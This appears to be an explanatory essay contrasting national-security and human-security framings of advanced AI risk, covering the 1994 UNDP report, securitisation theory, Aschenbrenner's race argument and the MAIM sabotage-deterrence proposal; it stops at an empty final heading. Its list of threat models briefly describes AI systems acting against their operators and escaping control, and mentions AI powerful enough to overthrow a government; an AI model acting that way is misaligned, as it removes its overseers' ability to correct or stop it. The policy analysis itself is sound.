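# Advanced AI Risk as Human Security or National Security

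## What national security and human security mean

National security is the protection of a state's territory, institutions and power relative to other states. Human security is the protection of individuals' lives, livelihoods and dignity, including from their own government. Diplomats and scholars have argued over the two ideas since the end of the Cold War, mostly when discussing weapons, wars, disease and poverty. The argument now extends to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that developers expect to build. A government that sees AI mainly as a danger to the state will worry about rival powers and stolen technology, while one that sees it mainly as a danger to people may first consider who gets hurt and whether they had any say in the matter.

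National security and human security are two ways of framing a problem. Each specifies whose safety is at stake, what counts as a threat and who should act. Two officials can agree on the facts about an AI system, including what it can do and how likely it is to fail, and still disagree about what to do first because they are trying to protect different things.

### Whose safety, from what, and who protects it

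Scholars use the term "referent object" for the thing whose survival or safety is at issue in a security claim. In national security it is the state, and in human security it is the person. The Refugee Studies Centre points out in *Human Security* that what is good for an individual does not always coincide with what keeps the state secure.

For most of the Cold War, governments assumed that protecting the state also protected the people in it. *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security* (Owen, 2004) traces this assumption to Thomas Hobbes, who thought it mattered little whether a person feared a local thief or an invading army. The state had to protect people from both, and in return they gave up their rights to it. Other Enlightenment writers, including Montesquieu and Condorcet, started from the security of the individual instead. The history of the word supports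 their view. *The Idea of Human Security* (Gasper, 2010) cites the historian Emma Rothschild's finding that for centuries "security" applied only to individuals.

| Question | National security | Human security |
|---|---|---|
| Whose safety counts? | The state's: its territory, institutions and power | That of individual people and their communities |
| What threatens it? | Mainly hostile states and their armies | Violence, hunger, disease, pollution and repression, including repression by people's own state |
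| Who does the protecting? | Governments, chiefly through armed forces and diplomacy | Governments, along with international bodies, civil society and the people at risk |

The Commission on Human Security, an independent body launched by Japan, described the state in *Human Security Now* (2003) as still the main provider of security but sometimes a threat to its own people. The commissioners concluded that national security and human security depend on each other. They also wanted people to be able to fend for themselves, which they called empowerment, because people who can only wait for the state's protection are badly placed when the state is the threat.

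### The 1994 Human Development Report

Human security came out of a UN office rather than a university, which Krause (2007), in *Towards a Practical Human Security Agenda*, considers the most striking thing about it. The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994* gave the term its first prominent use. The economist Mahbub ul Haq led the team that wrote the report. Ahead of a UN summit on social development in Copenhagen in March 1995, the team hoped that governments would move money from their Cold War armies to other uses.

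The UNDP team argued that governments had understood security too narrowly, as the defence of territory, the pursuit of national interests abroad or the avoidance of nuclear war, while most people worried more about threats in their daily lives. UNDP's field offices asked people around the world what made them feel secure. A schoolchild in Kuwait felt safe among family and friends, but had not felt safe during the Iraqi invasion. A man in Ecuador said that violence and delinquency made him feel most insecure, followed by the police. A defence ministry would more readily recognise the child's fear as a security concern than the man's, and the team wanted a concept that covered both.

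They defined human security in two parts: safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions to daily life. They then sorted the threats under seven components:

- Economic security, an assured basic income from work or, failing that, from public support.
- Food security, which requires that people can both reach food and afford it.
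- Health security, including protection from infectious disease and access to care.
- Environmental security, which covers clean water, breathable air and usable land.
- Personal security from physical violence, whether it comes from the state, a foreign army, a gang or a relative.
- Community security, under threat from ethnic conflict and social breakdown.
- Political security, meaning life in a society that honours basic human rights.

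The team's account of the Bengal famine of 1943 shows why the choice of referent object matters. Between two and three million people died, although grain supply per head was 9% higher than in 1941. An official who looked only at the total food supply would have seen nothing wrong, but wartime spending had pushed up prices and rural labourers could no longer afford to eat. The colonial government kept denying that there was a famine.

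Two older phrases link the components. "Freedom from fear" means safety from violence and repression, and "freedom from want" means that people can meet their basic needs. Franklin Roosevelt used both in a 1941 speech, and in 1945 the US secretary of state told his government that peace depended on achieving both. Ul Haq's team complained that the UN had since given more weight to freedom from fear.

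In the founding text of human security, the team wrote that the prospect of collective suicide by nuclear weapons was "always exaggerated", and contrasted it with the real and persistent threat of global poverty. They were playing down the kind of danger that most concerns people who fear an AI catastrophe, one that may be unlikely in any given year but would be final. Human security has emphasized everyday harms over rare disasters from the beginning, though nothing in its definition requires this, since people who die in a nuclear war have lost their security under any definition.

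### The narrow school, the broad school and the UN's compromise

Governments that took up the idea of human security soon disagreed about how broadly to define it. Canada and Norway led a narrow school, which limits human security to freedom from fear, meaning the removal of violence and the threat of it from people's everyday lives. Fourteen like-minded states formed the Human Security Network, whose foreign ministers began meeting annually in 1999. The narrow school's causes included the International Criminal Court, controls on small arms and the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

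Japan led the broad school, which also includes freedom from want. The school's main text is the report of the Commission on Human Security, chaired by Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. The commission defined human security as protecting the "vital core" of all human lives in ways that also enlarge people's freedom. It declined to list what the core contains, reasoning that people in different societies consider different things vital. Japan's Trust Fund for Human Security funded a wide range of projects. Krause mentions projects on food for farmers in East Timor, health in Tajikistan and Mongolia, and the rebuilding of schools in Kosovo.

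The narrow school has the better record in diplomacy. Owen, who does not belong to it, concedes that governments used the narrow definition to win most of the significant policy advances made in the name of human security, including the landmine treaty. This is decent evidence that limited aims are easier to achieve, but it does little to show that they protect the most people. Owen notes that a measure based on violence would miss 18 million deaths a year from communicable disease.

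A definition can also be too narrow. Gasper discusses one by the scholars Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong that covers only threats to physical survival from organised, intentional violence. He objects that it leaves out climate change, which has no conscious perpetrator. An AI system that killed people by accident would fall outside it for the same reason.

At the 2005 World Summit, governments promised to discuss and define human security in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly did so in *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), better known as resolution 66/290, which it adopted without a vote on 10 September 2012. In it, member states agreed on a common understanding of human security as an approach to help them deal with widespread threats to "the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people". They included freedom from want alongside freedom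 from fear, and so adopted the broad school's view, at least on paper.

The member states then limited the idea, agreeing that human security does not replace state security or involve force or coercion. Governments keep the primary responsibility for their citizens, outside help comes at their request, and states take on no new legal obligations. The member states also distinguished human security from the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that other states may step in, as a last resort by force, when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

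Many governments had insisted on these limits. According to the United Nations account of the 2012 debate, some speakers wanted the concept to cover only development issues that the governments concerned had identified themselves. Colonial history helps explain their caution. In E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty*, Giorgio Shani writes that many people in formerly colonised countries see human security as the latest of the "civilizing missions" that European empires used to justify their rule.

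States probably would not have agreed to resolution 66/290 without its limits, but those limits greatly weakened the concept of human security. Ul Haq's team had listed state torture as a threat to personal security. Under the resolution, a government that tortures its citizens also decides whether to ask for help on their behalf. Shani concludes that human security has failed to replace national security as the dominant way of thinking. Its supporters have not settled on a single meaning either. Kaldor (2024) reports in *Global Governance and Human Security* that the most recent uses of the term concern the role of traditional security providers, especially the military, a role she regards as essential.

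### The charge of vagueness

The best-known objection comes from Roland Paris, who in *Human Security* (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" and complained that it offers little guidance to policymakers who have to choose between competing goals. For example, a minister might have enough money for malaria nets, which serve health security, or police training, which serves personal security, but not both. The seven components include both kinds of security but give the minister no way to choose between them. Paris would still have kept the phrase as the name of a broad category of research within security studies.

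One reply is to set a threshold of severity. Owen (2004), in *Human Security*, an article that sums up 21 commentaries on the concept, proposed admitting threats by their severity, regardless of cause, so that a death from a flood counts the same as a death from a gun. In the companion piece on measurement, Owen borrowed the Ogata-Sen commission's test, under which a threat must be critical and pervasive and must endanger the vital core of people's lives. Mass abuses against a whole group would pass, but the suppression of religious freedom usually would not, and would remain a matter for human rights law. He tried the method in Cambodia, asking which threats were serious there instead of listing every threat in the world. He found thirteen, including landmines, flooding, HIV/AIDS and domestic violence, and could map where they clustered.

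This only partly answers the complaint. A threshold excludes minor troubles, but malaria and murder would both meet it, and the minister would still have to choose between them. Measuring how much each threat shortens lives would help, and Gasper describes work by Robert Picciotto and colleagues that weighs threats by their effect on people's chances of survival. A new technology is harder to assess because Owen wants the definition to follow from the threats "actually affecting people", and a catastrophe that has not happened yet affects nobody. Someone has to forecast it, and the dispute is often about the forecast itself.

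In reply, Krause concedes that the broad version is a "shopping list", and quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that if everything harmful is a security threat, the term becomes a loose synonym of "bad". He therefore favours the narrow definition. He argues that modern states exist to control organised violence, so human security in the narrow sense has a clear subject, which is how far a state keeps its citizens safe from force, including its own. This definition is clear because it leaves out other harms, and a reader who thinks disease or destitution matters as much as violence has no reason to accept that trade-off.

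Defenders of the broad definition sometimes reject the demand for precision. Tadjbakhsh (2014), in *Human security*, responds that every definition involves political choices, including a narrow one. That is true, but it doesn't help a minister set priorities. A better argument for the broad definition is that national security is also imprecise. "National interests" can cover almost anything, and defence ministries manage because they employ people to rank threats. Some of the problems Paris attributed to the concept of human security may arise because nobody has the job of ranking threats to it.

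### How an issue becomes a security issue

Krause also worries about the broad version because calling illiteracy a security threat may not help anyone learn to read, and the label can do damage. Here he draws on securitisation theory, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces to a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional link between security and survival, but asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of life and death, whether it is military, political, economic, environmental or about a society's identity.

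Their answer was that people make it one by talking. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares the process to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words does the deed. Stritzel (2007) quotes the definition that Buzan and Wæver later gave: a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object, and this enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures. The "war on drugs", one of Krause's examples, shows the steps:

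1. A speaker with some authority, such as a president, makes a claim about danger.
2. The claim names a threat, in this case illegal drugs.
3. It names a referent object that the threat could destroy, such as the nation or its children.
4. An audience, here legislators and voters, accepts the claim.
5. The government takes exceptional measures that people would normally resist, such as putting soldiers on police duty.

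If the audience does not accept the president's claim at the fourth step, doctors and the police continue to handle drugs within the ordinary budget. The theory does not settle whether the danger is real, because a speaker can securitise a real or an imaginary threat through the same steps.

Krause worries about the exceptional measures. He writes that some Western European governments have treated migration as a threat to their societies' identity, while economists generally agree that Europe needs migrants to support an ageing population. In July 2000 the UN Security Council declared that HIV/AIDS might threaten stability and security. Krause asks whether the usual responses to a security threat, which tend to be military and to shut people out, suit a public health problem.

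His question applies to human security as much as to national security. Ul Haq's team used the word "security" because they wanted governments to treat hunger and disease as urgently as war. They could not be sure that governments would respond urgently without also involving the military. Later writers have moved the referent object again, to humanity as a whole. "Macrosecuritisation" is securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, and "existential security" is Nathan Sears's term for protecting humanity's survival.

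### The dangers that "advanced AI risk" covers

People use the phrase "advanced AI risk" for several dangers at once, and often talk past each other as a result. Each danger has its own threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and to whom. The main ones overlap:

- Misuse: someone uses an AI system to do harm on purpose, for example to break into a hospital's computers or to help make a biological weapon.
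- Accident: a system fails and hurts people although nobody meant it to, as when a medical system recommends the wrong dose.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.
- Conflict between states: governments race each other for AI, or rely on it in a military crisis, and end up in a war they might have avoided.
- Concentration of power: a government, a company or a small group uses AI to replace the soldiers, officials or workers whose cooperation it once needed, and so escapes a check on what it can do.
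- Harm to users and workers: a chatbot encourages a vulnerable person's delusions, say, or an employer uses AI to monitor staff or to do without them.

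## The case for treating advanced AI as a national security matter

People who treat advanced AI as a national security matter consider conflict between states the greatest danger. Most also fear misuse and loss of control, but they expect the outcome of both to depend on which government is ahead and how closely its rivals follow. They write mainly about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The two fullest statements of the position differ on whether the United States should try to win a race to build it.

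### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligent systems, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the coming contest to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the US-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions and better sensors.

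Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because the country that had it could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night. They might make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and might even find an enemy's nuclear submarines, which until now have allowed nuclear powers to strike back after any attack. A dictator with the same technology could rule through robot police and automated surveillance, with no human soldiers who could mutiny. He therefore fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by states such as North Korea that might steal a finished system.

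Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead would make AI safer. Developers might need to pause for six months at the most dangerous point to check that they could still control their systems. A country two years ahead could pause and stay ahead, but a country two months ahead would probably keep going for fear of being overtaken. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He thinks the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither had much to gain by cheating and building a few more. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. Under the deal, China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs.

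A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the technology behind it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says a spy would want a model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system, and the lab's research methods. He thinks the methods could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power. By comparison, he estimates that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He worries most that China could steal a model capable of doing AI research just before such models start to improve one another rapidly. The United States would then lose its lead and the time that lead would have allowed for safety checks.

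Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale, on which level 4 would give a lab some chance against the most capable states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every leading US lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading labs are around levels 2 and 3 of a five-level scale from the RAND research institute. Level 5 is for a lab that a foreign state has made a priority target. The speaker's estimate is an informed guess, because the labs do not publish their levels.

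Aschenbrenner concludes in *IV. The Project* that the US government must take charge of superintelligence, and he compares leaving it to a startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. By 2027 or 2028, he expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project and to work for the government much as Boeing does. The project's leaders might, for example, have ambiguous safety tests on a new system and an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. They would then have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and Aschenbrenner doesn't want a chief executive to make that decision.

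Aschenbrenner trusts the American state with this power because its courts, laws and customs have restrained it for more than two centuries, and he mentions generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet he warns that a perfectly obedient robot army would free a dictator from the risk of a coup. Such an army would obey an American president just as completely. Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this problem. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on it would operate.

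Many of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts have come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who credits him with foreseeing the enormous spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies, the troubles of software firms and models that outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. His political forecasts have been less accurate. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard from May 2026, the labs had not merged, no coalition of democracies had formed and Washington had loosened its export controls. His deadline for the national project has not passed, so he may yet be right about it. He runs an investment fund that has bet heavily on companies supplying data centres, which gives him a financial interest in the AI boom.

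His policy depends on two claims that the forecasts that came true do not test: that a short lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that the leading country would use its lead to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

### Superintelligence Strategy and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but conclude that no state should race to build it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They fear rival states, terrorists who could use AI for hacking or virology, and loss of control. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

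Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why rivals would do this. Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even America's allies would be alarmed, because they too would be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system.

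Sabotage is feasible because the targets are exposed. The largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and a few powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government would begin with covert cyberattacks and, if the project continued, escalate as far as missile strikes on data centres. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. They hope that governments under this threat would eventually agree to inspections, because each would rather see what its rivals were doing than guess.

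Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore reject two of Aschenbrenner's main proposals. The first is a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had also recommended. They think rivals would attack such a project rather than wait for it to succeed. The second is to make American labs so secure that another superpower could not reach them. They oppose this because MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable.

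Nonproliferation is meant to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting or misusing advanced AI. Governments would track advanced chips to stop smuggling, while labs would protect their weights and build safeguards into their models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. It includes making more chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones.

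| | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen first? | The US government helps the labs to keep out foreign spies | Governments make clear which AI projects they would sabotage, and keep chips and weights from terrorists |
| Whom or what does it present as the main danger? | China, if it builds or steals superintelligence first | Any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence, terrorists, and AI systems that escape control |
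| Who would be in charge? | The US government, with allied democracies as partners and the labs as contractors | The governments of several major powers, each able to stop the others |

Critics doubt that governments could monitor their rivals' AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold points out that a sudden advance could take rivals by surprise. Satellites can photograph data centres but can't detect a better training method. A government might bomb a harmless project because it overestimated its rival's progress, or act too late because it underestimated it.

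Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these risks come from any race to superintelligence, and that clear red lines and inspections would reduce them. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would still help, because a determined racer would have to divert money into protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Making a racer slower and easier to spot would be an improvement, but it falls short of deterrence.

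### Why the state?

Both plans give the leading role to governments, most simply because governments can do things that companies cannot. Only a state can run a foreign intelligence service, ban chip exports or imprison someone for leaking secrets. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the most advanced model weights even after a lab had made an all-out private effort to protect them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) draws a comparison with Los Alamos, the secret town where the US government housed the scientists who built the atomic bomb, and says that even that level of security might not be enough.

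Companies also have weak incentives to protect secrets on the nation's behalf. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that would slow a lab's research by 10%. A lab that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors. But if every lab adopted them, the country would gain, because it would keep 90% of its progress instead of giving it all away. A government can impose the same rule on every lab, though it may not be good at keeping secrets itself. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

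Another argument is that governments find money quickly for emergencies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes completely in that time. He now says that the transparency laws and chip export controls he supported "are not enough". Aschenbrenner thinks a frightening enough demonstration of AI would end the delay, as the spread of Covid did in March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

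His examples only partly support the case for a national security approach. Covid was a health emergency, so a fast response evidently does not require a foreign enemy. The Manhattan Project started slowly even though the enemy was Nazi Germany. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research and had to wait months for it. American officials also ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible, and the full programme did not begin until December 1941. In both cases money came quickly only after politicians felt the danger was close.

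Defenders of the position also argue that if the United States paused, China would keep going and could catch up. The United States would then lose both its influence over the rules and its margin for safety. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, estimated in 2025 that the two countries were probably only months apart. By that estimate, the United States lacks the lead of about two years that Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

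Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, draws a different conclusion from the threat of theft. In a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and secrets. If China stole a system in the middle of rapid progress, he argues, American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano shares Aschenbrenner's threat model but proposes a pause, which shows that someone can believe in Chinese espionage and the military importance of AI without wanting to go faster.

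The oldest argument for the position is Hobbes's, that people cannot be safe in a state that cannot defend itself. A government that falls far behind in AI may be unable to protect its hospitals and power stations from foreign hackers, or its citizens from conquest. Supporters of human security, including the Ogata-Sen commission, largely accept this argument. But people need more than a secure state. The same AI that helps a government find foreign spies can help it track its own citizens, and a national security official has no professional reason to count that tracking as a harm.

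### Does racing mean giving up safeguards?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI raises national security problems but objects to how politicians and companies use the national security argument. He rejects the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that without it America would lose the race to China. The measure did not become law.

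Abiri examines the three benefits that deregulation is supposed to bring:

- A lasting lead. He reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, because AI is software and its capabilities spread quickly.
- Faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and gives the example of car makers, who developed better vehicles under environmental standards.
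- Greater national security. He expects the opposite, since weaker rules would help foreign propagandists and hackers first, then people trying to make biological weapons, and eventually leave everyone with systems they could not control.

The evidence on innovation is the weakest of the three. Much of it, as Abiri acknowledges, comes from research on environmental regulation. Companies subject to environmental rules do not usually fear that a few months' delay will let a rival dominate the world. The figures on the performance gap are a stronger objection. If rivals catch up within months, a country that abolishes a safety rule may gain very little time and will still lack the rule afterwards.

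Aschenbrenner would expect the gap to close, since he says labs protect their secrets badly, and he would respond by locking the labs down. He also believes that a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI systems can do AI research. If he is right, a 2% gap on today's tests is a poor guide to how much a small lead will matter then. Abiri's figures are therefore a strong reason not to give up safeguards on current models, but we can't infer from them what would happen in a much faster race.

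The main advocates of treating advanced AI as a national security matter do not ask for a free market. Aschenbrenner wants vetting, constant monitoring and slower research if security requires it. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to threaten the most reckless projects with sabotage. A company that prefers fewer rules can still quote their warnings about China and leave out the restrictions they propose. Truthdig's opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) says that the US administration can oppose any slowing of AI as strategically dangerous because it treats American primacy as a security imperative. Shahid Khan Naeem's Jacobin article *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls the rivalry with China a "convenient shield" for technology companies.

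Aschenbrenner is partly guilty of this himself. He says ordinary regulation would be too slow for a period of very rapid progress, which he compares to fighting a war. But he expected the government project to replace regulation. If officials accept his reasons for dismissing regulation and then never create the project, the public will have neither regulation nor the project.

### Does the race lower military standards?

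Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race is persuading the US military to accept AI systems that would fail its usual safety standards, and that this could leave the country weaker against China. A commander using an unreliable system may choose the wrong target or miss an attack. An adversary may also compromise the model.

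Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and later worked on nuclear power. Starr thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons against Japan, but he wanted any analysis of risk to take account of the public's attitudes and values. For nuclear power stations, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both jobs and justify lower standards by citing China and "speculative" dangers of human extinction.

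A defender of the national security position can concede most of this. The US military already has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that requires its engineers to remove hazards or reduce them to an acceptable level. A security official who wants reliable weapons should want AI developers to meet it. The official could add that delay also leads to deaths in a war, and that soldiers might reasonably accept an imperfect defence against drones if the alternative were none. That argument supports letting commanders take some risks openly, but not letting a supplier decide how safe its own product must be.

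Starr's method is harder to apply to the dangers that concern Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail because they have seen many fail. Nobody has a failure rate for superintelligence, and calling the danger speculative does not show that it is small. Risk management during the Cold War was not consistently careful either. Aschenbrenner thinks the world came through it with "too much luck", and points to the recollections of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans.

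### From winning to keeping options open

Some American strategists had moved away from a simple race by late 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action". RAND's researchers think nobody yet knows what the best policy for superintelligence will be, so the United States should act now to keep its choices open. They want the government to modernise its security agencies and to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, as Aschenbrenner would. They also want it to develop ways to verify international agreements, share the benefits of AI and preserve people's ability to make their own decisions.

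The US government has also shown some interest in talking to China before anyone has won the AI race. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a joint system for warning of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This is far less than a treaty, but Aschenbrenner would have withheld his offer to China until the United States was clearly ahead.

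RAND says it aims both to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity’s survival with agency", but Nathan Sears thought these two aims pull great powers in different directions. They would conflict if American researchers needed a six-month pause to keep control of a system and the pause allowed China to take the lead. A president who put national advantage first would have a reason to refuse the pause.

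## The case for treating advanced AI as a human security matter

A president who refused that pause would take a risk on behalf of everyone, including billions of people who can't vote in American elections. Those who treat advanced AI as a human security matter begin their argument with these people.

Proponents of the human security approach have written much less about superintelligence than Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks has. Most of their examples are systems already in use, such as facial recognition and software that screens job applicants, so some of their arguments need extending to cover more capable AI.

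### Who takes this view

The main official statement of this case is UNDP's *New threats to human security in the Anthropocene* (2022). It lists digital technology as one of four threats, along with violent conflict, inequality between groups and overstretched healthcare. It observes that people often assess digital technology "through a national security lens", and gives the example of a cyberattack on a communications network. A security official would see an attack on the country, while the report would also count the people who could no longer get information or organise.

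*AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024), a brief from the Technical University of Munich, covers only freedom from fear, partly because freedom from want would include too many topics. Much of the brief is about how AI can help. For instance, the UN refugee agency built a system to predict displacement, and the Red Cross uses forecasts of extreme weather to send aid early. A chapter from Chatham House, a British research institute, also emphasizes how AI can help.

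In October 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) discussed AI at an online event, part of a series it runs with the UN Trust Fund for Human Security. According to SIPRI (2026), participants considered how human security could inform rules for AI and how AI could serve development. They also heard about a guide for humanitarian institutions that want to write their own AI guidelines. The fund also pays for projects, and its *Launch of the UNTFHS Programme to Strengthen Youth Resilience* (2025) describes one in Uzbekistan that helps young people cope with cybercrime. This work is useful, but it is far removed from the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence.

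Many human rights authors reason similarly without using the term "human security". Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object that people discuss AI risk as if it were a property of the models. If the risk is in the model, the company's own engineers seem the obvious people to manage it, and hardly anyone asks who is accountable or how victims could obtain a remedy. Digital Government Hub's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* summarises a paper that likewise urges researchers to shift their focus from biased machines to the people whose rights are at risk. The choice of term matters to victims because a human right gives a person a legal claim against a state, whereas human security is a goal that a government may adopt.

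### When the state is the danger

Corrigan explains how one tool can both help and endanger the same people. Aid workers in a refugee camp can use facial recognition to reunite families and manage access to services. If the refugees fled a political crisis, a government could use the same system to pick out its opponents or members of an ethnic group. Corrigan notes that the Chinese company Huawei drew attention for indicating that its facial recognition could identify Uighurs, a persecuted minority.

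Aschenbrenner would agree about China, but supporters of human security apply the same test to democracies. UNDP mentions Black people whom prosecutors wrongly charged after police relied on facial recognition. It also reports that at least 64 governments used the technology for surveillance, while only three countries had banned it. Elections and courts might make abuse less likely in a democracy, but a citizen would still want to know what would happen if those safeguards failed.

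Protective measures have to pass this test as well. UNDP warns that governments have responded to online harm by expanding surveillance and regulating content, which can seriously threaten civil liberties. AI safety measures could create a similar problem. A government that monitored every large data centre to stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous system might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also learn a great deal about its critics. An official concerned with human security would want to limit what the monitors could collect and have someone outside the government oversee them.

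### People who bear the risk without a say

Harm from AI is likely to fall hardest on people with the weakest defences. UNDP reports that in 2020 the median time to detect a cyberattack was 17 days in the Americas, 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 76 in the Asia-Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa had 799 secure servers per million people, against a world average of 11,516. These figures predate today's AI systems, and the regions are too broad to separate rich countries from poor ones. Still, an AI system that is good at finding software flaws would probably do the most damage where attacks go unnoticed the longest.

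Developers can also overlook distant people by accident. Corrigan points out that schools and hospitals in African countries may look very different from those where developers train their systems. An army using AI to avoid bombing hospitals might still hit one that the system had not learned to recognise.

People in poorer countries may also have more to gain. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use the models for harder and more valuable tasks, sometimes in place of lawyers or teachers who were in short supply. This increased the benefits, but also the likelihood and severity of harm. The interviewees there were still generally positive. A person with no lawyer may reasonably accept help from a model that makes mistakes,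 and a foreign regulator who banned such uses to protect that person could leave them worse off. Giving people a say therefore has to include letting them ask for more AI.

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr wanted elected representatives to decide how much risk the public should accept. That can work for a power station, because its neighbours can vote, but no legislature represents everyone whom an uncontrolled AI system could harm. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point in July 2026, saying that all of humanity should shape AI, not a handful of powers.

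Domino and Weedon give an example of how few people are involved now. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to its new model, Fable 5. Officials cited national security but gave no clear process or standard of evidence, and they later lifted the restrictions. They may have had good reasons, but users in other countries had no way to find out or object.

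Under a modest version of the human security position, governments outside the race should receive the safety information they need to prepare and should take part in setting limits. A defender of the national security position would object that nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and that China would not ask them either. This is a good objection to requiring everyone's consent, but a weak one to sharing safety information and including more governments in setting limits.

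### Protecting people without disempowering them

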